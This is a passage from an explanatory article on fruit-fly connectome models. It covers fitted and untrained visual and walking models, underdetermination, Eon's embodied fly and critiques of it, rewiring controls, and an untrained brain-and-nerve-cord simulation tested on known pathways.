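Lappalainen and colleagues also built reduced versions of the model. In one, they kept the whole connectome but gave the neurons and synapses random parameters, training only the decoder. This version still predicted the preferences for light and dark accurately, so the perfect score on 32 cell types owes little to the fitting. This makes sense because each inhibitory connection turns a brightening signal into a darkening one and each excitatory connection passes it on unchanged, so many of these preferences can be worked out from the signs of the connections without knowing any cell's speed.

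Motion was different. With random parameters, the model was poor at predicting which cells are sensitive to direction and which direction they prefer.

Training couldn't make up for missing wiring. Models predicted neural activity poorly when the team trained them with only a list of which cell types connect. When the team supplied the connections between individual cells but not the synapse counts, the right cells became sensitive to direction, but the models didn't reliably predict which direction they preferred. The results also depended on having many cell types. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type and the four T5 subtypes into another didn't make the predictions worse. But merging all the cell types into just two, excitatory and inhibitory, made the model about as bad as the one with random parameters.

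These comparisons should be less prone to the false advantage Liu warned about, because Lappalainen and colleagues separately trained each version with missing wiring, so training could find parameters that worked for that version.

### Fifty models that disagree

All 50 models in the main ensemble have the same wiring and learned the same task, but they don't all work the same way. Their T4c responses to film clips fall into three groups.

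| T4c's preferred direction in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Up, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The correct group's error is the lowest, but only about 0.4% lower than that of the group with the direction backwards. Both groups solve the task because the decoder can learn to use a downward detector as easily as an upward one. Across the ensemble, models with lower task error tended to better predict the direction sensitivity of T4, T5 and their inputs. The correlation was 0.60, which accounts for a bit over a third of the variation, so low task error is useful but far from conclusive evidence that a model works like the fly.

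The team traced the difference between the upward and downward groups to two inputs of T4c, Mi4 and Mi9. In real flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. In the models that get T4c's preferred direction backwards, these responses are swapped. A researcher who measured only T4c's preferred direction could therefore rule out the wrong models and learn how Mi4 and Mi9 respond without recording from either.

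The ensemble also predicted that five less familiar cell types, including TmY4, might be sensitive to the motion of bright edges. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, made a different prediction about TmY4 without fitting or simulating anything. He mapped where its inputs come from in the visual field and found that they form a horizontal strip. From this he predicted that TmY4 responds to horizontal edges, probably dark ones.

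Both could be right, since a neuron can have more than one preference. Still, recording from TmY4 would be a good test, because neither prediction was made to fit a known answer. The untrained model in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* matches Seung's prediction for TmY4, but the match isn't independent evidence, because the model uses the same kind of wiring data and no recordings. Many other cell types could be tested this way. Seung notes that physiologists had recorded visual responses from less than 20% of the 200-plus types that lie entirely within the optic lobe.

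### One wiring, two behaviors

The 50 models' predictions differ because many parameter settings fit the same wiring and task but give different neural activity. This underdetermination can occur with only two neurons.

Suppose that neurons A and B inhibit each other through ten synapses each way, and that both receive a steady input of 12, in arbitrary units. The connectome shows the ten synapses but not their strength, $c$. If $g = 10c$ is the total strength in each direction, the voltages follow

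$$\tau\frac{dA}{dt} = -A + 12 - g\,[B]_+, \qquad \tau\frac{dB}{dt} = -B + 12 - g\,[A]_+.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows what happens to the difference between them while both are active:

$$\tau\frac{d(A-B)}{dt} = (g-1)(A-B).$$

If each synapse is weak, say $c = 0.05$, then $g$ is 0.5 and the difference shrinks. Both neurons settle at $12/1.5 = 8$, whatever state they started in. If $c = 0.2$, then $g$ is 2 and any small difference grows. One neuron rises to 12 and pushes the other down to $12 - 24 = -12$, where it has no effect. The neuron that starts ahead stays ahead, so the pair works as a simple memory.

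The two circuits would look identical under an electron microscope. Training might not distinguish them either, because an optimizer could produce either circuit if the task only required at least one of the neurons to respond to the input.

Recording from neuron A alone would be enough to predict B's activity. If A is at 8, then $g$ must be 0.5 and B must also be at 8. If A is at 12, B must be silent and $g$ could be anything above 1, so a modeler can predict what B does without finding the true strength of its synapses.

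### How many neurons would someone have to record?

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of this problem for larger networks. They simulate a "teacher" network that stands in for a real brain, then build a "student" with the same connectome but without the teacher's single-neuron parameters, such as each neuron's gain (how steeply its output rises with its input) and bias (a constant added to the input). An optimizer adjusts the student's parameters until it matches the activity of some of the teacher's neurons. The researchers then check whether the student also matches the neurons it wasn't fitted to.

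Knowing a network's wiring and its task is often not enough to predict its activity. In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran described networks with the same connections that could perform the same task with different dynamics. But when a "student" network was also fitted to recordings from a small subset of neurons in the "teacher" network it was meant to reproduce, its activity came to agree with the teacher's. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from the circuit that controls a larva's muscles and the other from the adult's internal compass. Without the connectome, matching the recorded neurons revealed little about the others.

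The most encouraging result is that the number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly how many independent patterns it takes to describe what all the neurons are doing together. In the fly's compass, for example, the neurons form a ring, and the active ones make a single bump that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Anyone who knows where the bump is can say roughly what every neuron is doing, and doubling the number of neurons in the ring wouldn't change that. The theory also identifies which neurons are most useful to record.

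This result may not extend to a real fly brain. The student and teacher follow the same equations, so the student lacks only the right parameter values. A real brain also has neuromodulation and electrical connections that the student's equations may be unable to represent with any parameter values. And a fly that walks, feeds and courts probably uses many more patterns of activity than its compass alone does.

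Lappalainen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They copied the networks' connections but not the connection strengths, then trained the copies on the same digits. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80%, it fell to 0.38. Sparse wiring helps because it leaves fewer unknown strengths and fewer ways to do the task. When the copies also had a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. The fly model falls between the cases with and without strength estimates, because synapse counts give relative strengths within each pair of cell types but no absolute ones.

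Training models on harder tasks may also make their predictions agree more. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering which way a set of switches was last flipped. As the tasks got harder, separately trained networks became more alike in their dynamics but less alike in their connection weights. These networks had no connectome, so the result may not carry over to fly models. If it does, modelers could narrow the range of predictions by training a model of the fly's visual system on several of that system's tasks at once. But agreement in the models' activity wouldn't show that their parameters match the fly's.

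### Fitting to flies with silenced neurons

Two models can also make the same predictions about everything a normal fly does but different predictions about what happens when a researcher interferes with it. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes a version of this problem in single neurons, where cells with very different internal settings can behave alike in isolation but respond very differently to the same disturbance.

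In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by including the disturbances in the training data. They studied how a male fly uses vision to chase and sing to a female. Much of what he sees reaches the central brain through a bottleneck of visual projection neurons. The team silenced 23 types of these neurons, one type per male, and recorded the males' courtship.

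They then trained a neural network to predict the male's movements and song from a reconstruction of what he had seen over about the last 300 milliseconds. The middle of the network had 23 units, one for each cell type. When the training data came from a male with a silenced cell type, they set the matching unit to zero. This method, which the team calls knockout training, forces each unit to contribute to behavior as the real neurons it represents do.

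To see whether the units also respond like those neurons, the team recorded from five of the cell types while males watched a simulated female. The network had never been trained on neural recordings, yet its units accounted for about 35% of the variation in the responses after correcting for noise, more than the same network trained without knockouts. When the researchers used some of the recordings to fit a weighted combination of all 23 units to each cell type, the figure rose to about 65%, so training on behavior alone had not produced the best available match. Part of the gap may also come from the animals' state, since the recorded males were held in place and not courting.

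Cowley and colleagues built their network without a connectome. In it, 23 units each represent a real cell type, while everything before and after them is ordinary machine learning that the team didn't intend to resemble the fly. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the network could only be a simulation, not an emulation, even if its predictions were perfect. But it has an advantage over Lappalainen's model in predicting what a courting male does when one of these cell types stops working, because its training data included how males behaved with each type disabled.

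Studies in mice suggest that biological structure and fitting work well together. According to the editors' assessment, *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* shows that networks with biological constraints generalize better to disturbed conditions than standard networks do. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of about 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex to brief responses to moving stripes. The model then reproduced responses to natural scenes. Neither team had a complete wiring diagram.

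### A walking rhythm that survives random parameters

Another way to deal with unmeasured parameters is to draw them at random many times and trust only the results that recur. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* to look for the source of the walking rhythm.

Many animals can produce rhythmic movements using circuits called central pattern generators, which need no rhythmic input. Nobody had identified the neurons of such a circuit for walking in any animal when John Tuthill, a neurobiologist at the University of Washington, proposed looking for one by simulating the fly's nerve cord. His colleague Bingni Brunton told The Transmitter that she had called it a terrible idea that would never work (*Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, 2026).

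Their model covers the neurons that control the front legs: 1,318 descending neurons, 3,142 neurons that connect to motor neurons, and 144 leg motor neurons. It represents each neuron's activity as a firing rate rather than individual spikes. Each neuron also has four unmeasured properties (a gain, a threshold, a maximum rate and a time constant), so the model has 18,416 unknown values. For every run, the team drew all of these values from ranges that seemed biologically plausible. No neuron could produce a rhythm by itself.

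The team switched on each of the 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn, with a steady input and 16 sets of random parameters. Only 37 gave the leg motor neurons a strong rhythm. DNg100 was among the best. It is the same neuron as BDN2, one of the walking neurons in Sapkal and colleagues' study of halting. The team then switched on DNg100 with 1,024 sets of parameters in each of two nerve cord connectomes, one male and one female, and it reliably produced a rhythm in both.

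To find where the rhythm came from, the researchers removed neurons from the model one by one and put back any whose removal stopped the rhythm. In 62% of 1,024 attempts on the male connectome, this left the same three neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). DNg100 excites E1, and E1 excites E2 through 539 synapses. E2 then excites I1, which silences both E1 (through 531 synapses) and E2. I1 then loses its input, and steady excitation from DNg100 restarts the cycle.

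The team tested two predictions in headless flies. In the model, stronger input to DNg100 made the rhythm faster. In seven flies, brighter light on DNg100 made the legs step faster, though the difference was clear only between the dimmest light and the two brighter ones. The second test was harder because nobody had studied the function of DNb08, another descending neuron. The model predicted that DNb08 would make the legs move rhythmically, and it did in ten flies. The movements looked less like walking than like the searching or flailing of an insect whose feet have lost contact with the ground.

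The DNb08 result confirms a prediction made in advance. But both neurons had scored very high in the simulation, so the experiments can't show how often the model misses neurons that do drive a rhythm. The model's rhythm also roughly matches the stepping rate of real flies, at 7 to 15 steps per second, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rate depends on the time constants, and the team chose their range.

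The simulation did not produce consistent timing between the left and right legs. Some muscles that a walking fly probably needs, including the main ones that bend the tibia, were inactive or had no rhythm. Pugliese and colleagues suggest that feedback from the legs, the mechanics of the body or neuromodulation may supply what is missing.

A second team, including Salil Bidaye of the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience, started from experiments on flies and arrived at a partly similar circuit. They studied headless flies that walked on slippery surfaces, hung in the air, or had their legs cut short, then searched the connectome for neurons that could explain the results. Their preprint, *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, gives evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator. According to The Transmitter, the team's proposed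 circuit has five neurons. One of them is also in the three-neuron circuit, and two are in the larger circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found downstream of DNb08. The proposed circuit also includes a route by which each side could inhibit the other. The simulation had no working version of this route.

This supports the general idea more than the exact list of cells. Both teams searched wiring diagrams of the same species, so some overlap is unsurprising, and each found neurons that the other didn't. A direct test would silence E1 or E2 in a fly while activating DNg100. The model predicts that this would stop the rhythm, but the experiment needs new fly lines that target only those neurons.

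Random parameters worked for walking but failed for the direction of motion, probably because the walking result depends less on exact values. A strong loop of excitation and delayed inhibition will oscillate at many settings, and Pugliese and colleagues acknowledge that they counted any rhythm in the leg motor neurons as a success. T4c's preference for upward motion depends on which of several inputs is slower, so most random settings fail to reproduce it.

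### What fitting costs

Fitting clearly improved the predictions about motion. In their abstract, Lappalainen and colleagues write that they can predict neural activity from measurements of "only the connectivity", for a "specified neural computation". The second condition is important because the optimizer also used the fact that this circuit detects motion, which researchers knew from decades of experiments on flies. When a fitted model correctly predicts T4 activity, its success is therefore evidence about the wiring and the task together, and only the versions with random parameters or missing wiring show how much each contributes.

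For much of the brain, researchers couldn't specify a task to train the model on. Nobody knows precisely what a neuron like Usnea does in feeding, for example. Researchers could instead fit the model to recordings, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar propose, but then they would have to test it on neurons or conditions left out of the fit. Connecting a brain model to a simulated body through a trained interface is also risky, because the interface may learn to produce the behavior by itself.

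Fitting can also hide a missing mechanism. The optimizer reduces error by adjusting whatever parameters it has, so if real flies rely partly on electrical connections that the model leaves out, it may adjust a chemical synapse to produce the same effect. Such a model could match every recording so far and still mispredict the effect of silencing that synapse. Shiu's model can't compensate in this way, which is why its failure on Usnea was informative.

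Fitted models are still useful for planning experiments. Srinivas Turaga, who co-led the visual study, said in an NPR story carried by The Public's Radio that the aim was to find the motion detector "that does it the way the fly does", rather than the best possible one. Cowley, who wasn't involved in that study, said he was already using the model to see what to expect before recording from a neuron.

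## When a simulated fly walks, how much of the behavior comes from its connectome?

Turaga also helped to build a simulated fly that walks without any connectome. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a jointed model of a female fly, built from microscope images of its parts. The model has 67 segments and 102 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The MuJoCo physics engine calculates the forces on it from the ground, gravity and the air.

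An ordinary neural network controls the legs. The team used reinforcement learning to train it to imitate about 64 minutes of recordings of walking flies, rewarding it most when the simulated body and legs tracked the real fly's. To steer the trained fly, a user supplies six numbers at each moment that specify the desired change in position and orientation. The network combines these with readings from sensors in the simulated body and outputs 59 control signals, most to the legs.

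The simulated fly walks very realistically even though it has no brain model. Like real flies, it keeps at least three feet on the ground, keeps more down at slow speeds, and shortens its steps on the inside of a turn. A lifelike gait alone is therefore not evidence for a brain model.

The other widely used body, NeuroMechFly, was built from X-ray scans. It has 65 segments and 122 degrees of freedom, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. According to the review *The embodied brain* (2026), its second version added walking controllers inspired by biology, as well as vision and smell. The developers also trained a higher-level controller to steer the fly over rough ground by sight and smell.

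To drive one of these bodies, a connectome model needs an interface with two halves. The sensory half turns events in the simulated world into neural activity, for example by setting how fast the sugar neurons fire when a leg touches food. The motor half turns the activity of chosen neurons into movement. Biologists have measured few of these relationships, so modelers set them by hand or train another network to supply them. Either way, most of the behavior can come from the interface rather than the connectome. If six numbers are enough to make a body walk anywhere, a brain model that supplies bad ones will make it wander aimlessly, but its legs will still move like a fly's.

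### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a simulated fly. The fly walks across sand toward slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae when dust builds up, then walks on and eats. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly brain flickers beside it. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

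The technical details are in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which the company published on March 10. The brain is the model of Shiu and colleagues, and the body is the second version of NeuroMechFly. They exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the simulated world, such as a leg touching sugar, sets the firing of chosen sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 ms.
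3. Software reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands, such as how fast to walk and how sharply to turn.
4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses next.

| In the video | Neurons stimulated | Neurons read out |
|---|---|---|
| Walks toward food | Taste neurons | oDN1 for speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for turning |
| Cleans its antennae | Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae | Descending neurons for antennal grooming |
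| Eats | Taste neurons | The motor neuron MN9 |

The brain model already produced the feeding and grooming responses without a body, so only the steering and the closed loop are new.

None of the neurons in the table directly controls the simulated fly's legs. FlyWire ends at the neck, so Eon had no nerve cord to simulate. Instead, the company slightly modified NeuroMechFly's walking controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The neuron oDN1 only sets the walking speed. Eon's engineers also had to decide how much turning a given firing rate should cause, and they say they chose such values by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. In real flies, descending neurons work in groups, and some activate others.

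Vision contributes even less. Eon runs the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues on what the simulated fly sees and feeds the predicted activity into the brain model, but the company calls these signals "decorative" because they have little influence on what the fly does. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* says that the flickering brain beside the fly shows activity from the visual model, so viewers could easily think that vision influences the fly more than it does.

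The 15 ms exchange is probably a smaller problem for walking. A fly's step lasts roughly 70 to 140 ms, so the brain model can update its commands several times per step while the controller handles the movement between updates. Eon says the interval may be too long for some other behaviors.

Eon compares the descending neurons in its model to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but a car corners smoothly whoever turns the wheel, so we can't judge the brain model by how smoothly the fly walks.

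### What Eon claimed

The simulated fly's brain model is untrained, but its walking comes from a controller trained to mimic flies. Publicity text republished by Human Progress described several behaviors "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". In a passage that Futurism quoted, Wissner-Gross told viewers that they were not watching "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", which is fair as a description of the brain model but misleading about the walking.

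Andregg wrote that the fly works "with only 4 things": the connections; their weights, based on synapse counts; the excitatory and inhibitory signs; and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. He left out the trained controllers and the hand-chosen mappings, which the fly needs to walk. He did acknowledge that Eon couldn't trace the real motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the body, and that the fly can't form long-term memories.

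Eon Systems was much more careful in its technical account. The company says the model mostly lacks hunger, arousal, hormones and learning, among other things, and warns readers not to treat the fly as proof that structure alone can produce an animal's full range of behavior. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

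The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the whole connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation adds that the scene may be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so nobody can tell whether the brain model is making any decisions.

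Both points are good reasons to disregard the video as evidence of an upload, but they don't show that the connectome contributes nothing. The brain model underlying Eon's fly does predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming. Simulating a body could teach us something about steering, because the earlier tests of feeding and grooming didn't cover how taste affects the neurons that turn a walking fly. Eon could test the connectome's role in steering by shuffling it and seeing whether the fly still reaches the banana.

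Eon hasn't published such a test. Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if attached to NeuroMechFly in this way, and that Eon hadn't released enough detail to tell whether its model does better. When The Decoder covered the announcement in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had posted code for the 2024 brain model but not for the connection to the body.

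Andregg has since said that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that, if so, Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload before anyone gave it a body.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton and Tuthill, who had used simulations to look for the fly's walking rhythm, responded to Eon with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), their team gave a simulated fly the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs.

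They used the fly body that Vaxenburg and colleagues had built. It has 42 actuators in its legs and 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how quickly these are changing. The team fed random mixtures of the sensor readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They set the strengths of the worm's connections from signed synapse counts and didn't train them. They did train a decoder network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The decoder first compressed that activity into 16 numbers, and it was rewarded for matching the joint angles of real walking flies.

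The resulting fly walked with realistic joint angles and well-coordinated legs. This is no evidence of how flies walk, because a worm moves by wiggling, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. In steady walking, each joint repeats the same movement every step, so its angle depends only on $\varphi$, the point the fly has reached in the step cycle. Two signals a quarter of a cycle apart are enough to identify that point:

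$$x = \cos\varphi, \qquad y = \sin\varphi, \qquad \theta_k = h_k(x, y).$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the angle of joint $k$. A decoder that learns the right function $h_k$ for each joint can produce any steady gait from these two signals, wherever they come from. In the sphinx, leg sensors keep the worm's neurons cycling in time with the steps. The decoder can learn to produce the gait as long as the worm's network preserves enough of that timing information.

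Eon attached a few hand-picked neurons to controllers that could already walk, whereas the sphinx's decoder had to learn to walk using the worm's activity. In a review *eLife* published with the paper, one reviewer noted that Eon had disclosed too little to give Brunton's team a clear target to refute. The sphinx is better understood as a warning about trained interfaces in general, including those in more carefully documented projects.

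The reviewers also noted that Brunton's team hadn't tested its claim that a randomly connected network could work just as well as the worm's connectome. One reviewer asked the team to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled copy or some other simple dynamical system. Without those controls, we can't rule out that the worm's wiring might be helping. Another reviewer pointed out that worms move rhythmically, so the decoder may be using circuits that evolved to produce oscillations.

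Walking may also be an unusually easy test. The third reviewer suspected that the worm's connectome would have more trouble with visual navigation or tracking the fly's heading than with walking, because many different circuits can produce a rhythm. The same reviewer asked whether, if the team had used a fly connectome and sensible sensory connections, they could have told from the results whether the model was meaningful. The sphinx leaves this question open, since everyone knew from the start that the model was wrong.

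### Training a network shaped like the connectome

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their model with rewired and random networks. They used a real fly connectome, FlyWire, but trained nearly everything around it.

In their model, 32 numbers describe the state of each neuron. At each step, the model updates them with

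$$M = WH, \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = f(m_v, \eta_v).$$

The matrix $H$ holds the states of all the neurons and $W$ holds the signed synapse counts, so $m_v$, the row of $M$ for neuron $v$, is the neuron's total weighted input. A small trained network, $f$, then calculates the neuron's new state. All neurons share the same $f$, but each has its own trained description, $\eta_v$, which stands in for properties the connectome doesn't record.

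The interface has little to do with biology. A trained encoder compresses 1,253 sensory readings into 32 numbers and sends the same 32 to every sensory neuron, so a light receptor gets the same signal as a taste neuron. A trained decoder converts the states of the output neurons into 59 control signals for Vaxenburg's simulated fly body. The team first trained the whole system to copy Vaxenburg's controllers, which are networks that imitate flies, and then improved it with reinforcement learning.

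Jin and colleagues also made glutamate excitatory. The same change abolished the effect of bitter taste in Shiu's model, but Jin's simulated fly still walks, turns and flies, presumably because training can compensate for synapses that have the wrong sign. Its performance is therefore weak evidence that its connectome is working as it does in a real fly.

Their controls address a different question, which is whether the real wiring makes a better controller than other wirings. The team trained each alternative in the same way and measured how far the fly's orientation strayed from its target, in degrees:

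| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome with synapse counts | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Connectome, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

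In the rewired network, every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections but has different partners. The real connectome does better in every condition. Jin and colleagues say that its advantage grows as the task gets harder, but their comparison is unfair because they gave synapse counts only to the connectome. In the second row of the table, which removes this difference, the advantage is 2.9 degrees on the easiest task and 2.6 on the hardest, so it doesn't grow.

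The advantage of 2 to 3 degrees may not depend on the fly's exact wiring, because this kind of shuffle also destroys broad features of the brain, such as its division into regions and into left and right halves. A shuffle that kept those features would show how much they contribute to the advantage. Jin and colleagues' model also beat five standard kinds of graph network by a wide margin, but those comparisons are hard to interpret because the other networks had only 4 to 16 numbers per neuron, while theirs had 32.

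*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), from another group, reports a different result. A trained network's apparent advantage from the connectome vanished when the control networks kept each neuron's number of connections. The researchers trained five rewired versions three times each, and the difference in error stayed near zero. Both results may be correct for their own tasks and training methods. But anyone who compares a connectome only with a completely random network is likely to overestimate how much the connectome's specific wiring helps.

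### Flies playing video games

After Google and the Janelia research campus released the MaleCNS connectome, developers began posting videos of "fly brains" playing games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one project in which each frame of the shooter *Doom* stimulates sensory neurons, software converts neural activity into game controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine neurons. In another project, Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls in *Super Mario 64*.

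The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind these projects. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he writes that most of those he could check don't have a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of a demo that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had said that it was overtrained on a single song and couldn't play others, so it barely used what it saw. Other projects trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself. Mineault likes that the demos get people interested in neuroscience, but he says the connectome is "beside the point" in these cases.

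### Separating the connectome from the interface

Comparing the real connectome with rewired versions is the most direct way to measure what the connectome adds. If the interface has trained parts, researchers should retrain them for each rewired network, as Jin and colleagues did. Otherwise, a decoder fitted to the real network's activity will probably fail on any other network, which would make the real wiring seem special even if it isn't.

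Removing the trained parts gives a cleaner test of what the connectome contributes. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 neurons from the leg circuits of MaleCNS and a similar number from an older map of another male's nerve cord. They took all the connection strengths from synapse counts. The only input was a steady signal to the two DNg100 neurons, which start a fly walking, and the output was the activity of the leg motor neurons, grouped by the muscles they control. The model had no body and no decoder.

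They compared each real nerve cord with at least 30 rewired versions, which ranged from fully random connections to shuffles within each leg and group of related neurons. They searched the same 132 combinations of three overall settings for every network, so the real wiring didn't have the kind of advantage Liu warned about.

Rhythm is a poor test of whether the specific wiring matters, because 19 of 40 rewired versions of MaleCNS could produce a stronger rhythm than the original. This supports the reviewer's suspicion that the sphinx's task was too easy. It also means the rhythm in Pugliese's simulation wasn't enough to show that the specific wiring mattered, although the three-neuron circuit found there may still be the right one.

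What did depend on the wiring was coordination between opposing muscles. To bend and straighten a joint, a fly has to activate the two muscle groups in turn. Guan and colleagues scored this with

$$S = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{p} G_p\,\bigl[-\rho(e_p, f_p)\bigr],$$

where $e_p$ and $f_p$ are the activities of the motor neurons for the two opposing groups at joint $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. $G_p$ is 1 if both groups are substantially active and 0 if they aren't. If all 20 pairs alternated perfectly, $S$ would be 1. If they all moved together, it would be −1.

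| | Real wiring | Best rewired network |
|---|---|---|
| MaleCNS | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Older male nerve cord | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The researchers then looked for the cause. In the real connectomes, a neuron that excites one muscle group usually inhibits the opposing group through an intermediate cell. The physiologist Charles Sherrington described this arrangement, called reciprocal innervation, more than a century ago. None of the rewired networks had it. When the researchers swapped inputs between the motor neurons of opposing groups, the alternation disappeared, but swapping the same kinds of inputs within each group preserved 81 to 96% of the score. These tests make the result much more convincing because they show that the behavior depends on a specific feature of the wiring.

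Even so, 0.31 is far from the coordination of a walking fly. Fewer than half of the muscle pairs contributed, and the real wiring's advantage was clearest at the joint where the leg meets the body. The result also depends on modeling glutamate as inhibitory. In earlier simulations that made it excitatory, the real wiring had no advantage over the rewired networks that kept groups of related neurons intact.

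The same approach can work with a body. Minnick and colleagues connected an untrained model of the brain and nerve cord to NeuroMechFly using two fixed rules, and their fly reached 95% of the odor sources, compared with 18% for a rewired version. When they replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached only 2%, so a lucky sequence of movements doesn't explain its success. But the body's own controller still produces the steps, so this is evidence about navigation rather than leg coordination.

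Another test is to silence the same neuron in the model and in living flies, then compare what each can no longer do. For Eon's fly, some of the results follow directly from the interface. Since oDN1 sets the walking speed, silencing it should stop the simulated fly from moving forward. But when Sapkal and colleagues silenced oDN1 in real flies, it made no clear difference. It would be more useful to silence neurons several synapses upstream, which nobody chose when building the interface. If silencing one of them made both the model and the real fly miss the food in the same way, researchers could attribute much of the behavior to the connectome.

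The most convincing results would be predictions that researchers publish before doing the experiment, as with Ir94e neurons in feeding and DNb08 in leg movement. Guan and colleagues' simulations offer some candidates. No single cell type was especially important for alternation, and cutting the connections of 13A and 13B neurons, which can make the legs bend and straighten during grooming, disrupted it no more than cutting other connections of the same total strength. If silencing those neurons in a walking fly destroyed the alternation, the model would be wrong about how the nerve cord produces it.

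## What does an untrained brain and nerve cord do in a simulated body?

Modelers can decide what would count as success before running a simulation. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behaviour from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did this for almost every test of their odor-seeking fly.

The modelers turned the whole BANC connectome into a spiking network with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. That is more neurons than the BANC team counts, partly because the modelers kept every cell in the list of connections, including about 6,300 glia (support cells), which hardly ever fired. The neurons use the same equations and constants as Shiu's brain model, including 0.275 mV per synapse. Shiu and colleagues chose that value to suit the FlyWire brain, and nobody readjusted it for BANC, which has fewer usable synapses. Leaving it unchanged makes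 the tests strict, but some failures may only mean that 0.275 mV is the wrong value for this dataset.

### Fifteen known pathways

The team first tested the network without a body. They chose 15 pathways whose roles in living flies were already known, stimulated the neurons at the start of each, and recorded a specified target for three seconds.

To pass, the target had to fire at least 0.1 spikes per second faster with stimulation than without it, with a larger margin required if it was already active. The effect also had to be less than half as large in a rewired control, and it had to meet a criterion based on what the pathway does in a living fly.

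In the rewired control, every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs and the sign and strength of each outgoing connection, but its partners are random cells from anywhere in the brain or nerve cord. The rewiring destroys nearly all direct links between any two cell types, so almost any real pathway should fail. Unlike the gentler shuffles that Guan and colleagues used, this control can't show how much of the wiring's detail a pathway needs.

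| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed | Sugar activating MN9, the proboscis motor neuron; bitter taste suppressing that response; LPLC2 visual neurons activating the giant fiber, an escape neuron; LPLC2 and LC4 together doing the same; the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3 activating the legs on one side; the grooming neuron DNg12 activating the front legs |
| Worked only with something added | The giant fiber activating the jump muscle's motor neuron (added gap junction); the steering neuron DNa01 (background activity, and only from the left) |
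| Wrong sign | DNp09, which starts forward walking in real flies but reduced leg activity in the model, again with background activity |
| Direction unclear | MDN, which makes real flies walk backward |
| Failed | Sugar on the legs activating MN9; LC4 alone at the planned stimulation rate; LC16, which makes flies retreat; LC10a, used in courtship, whose effect survived the rewiring |

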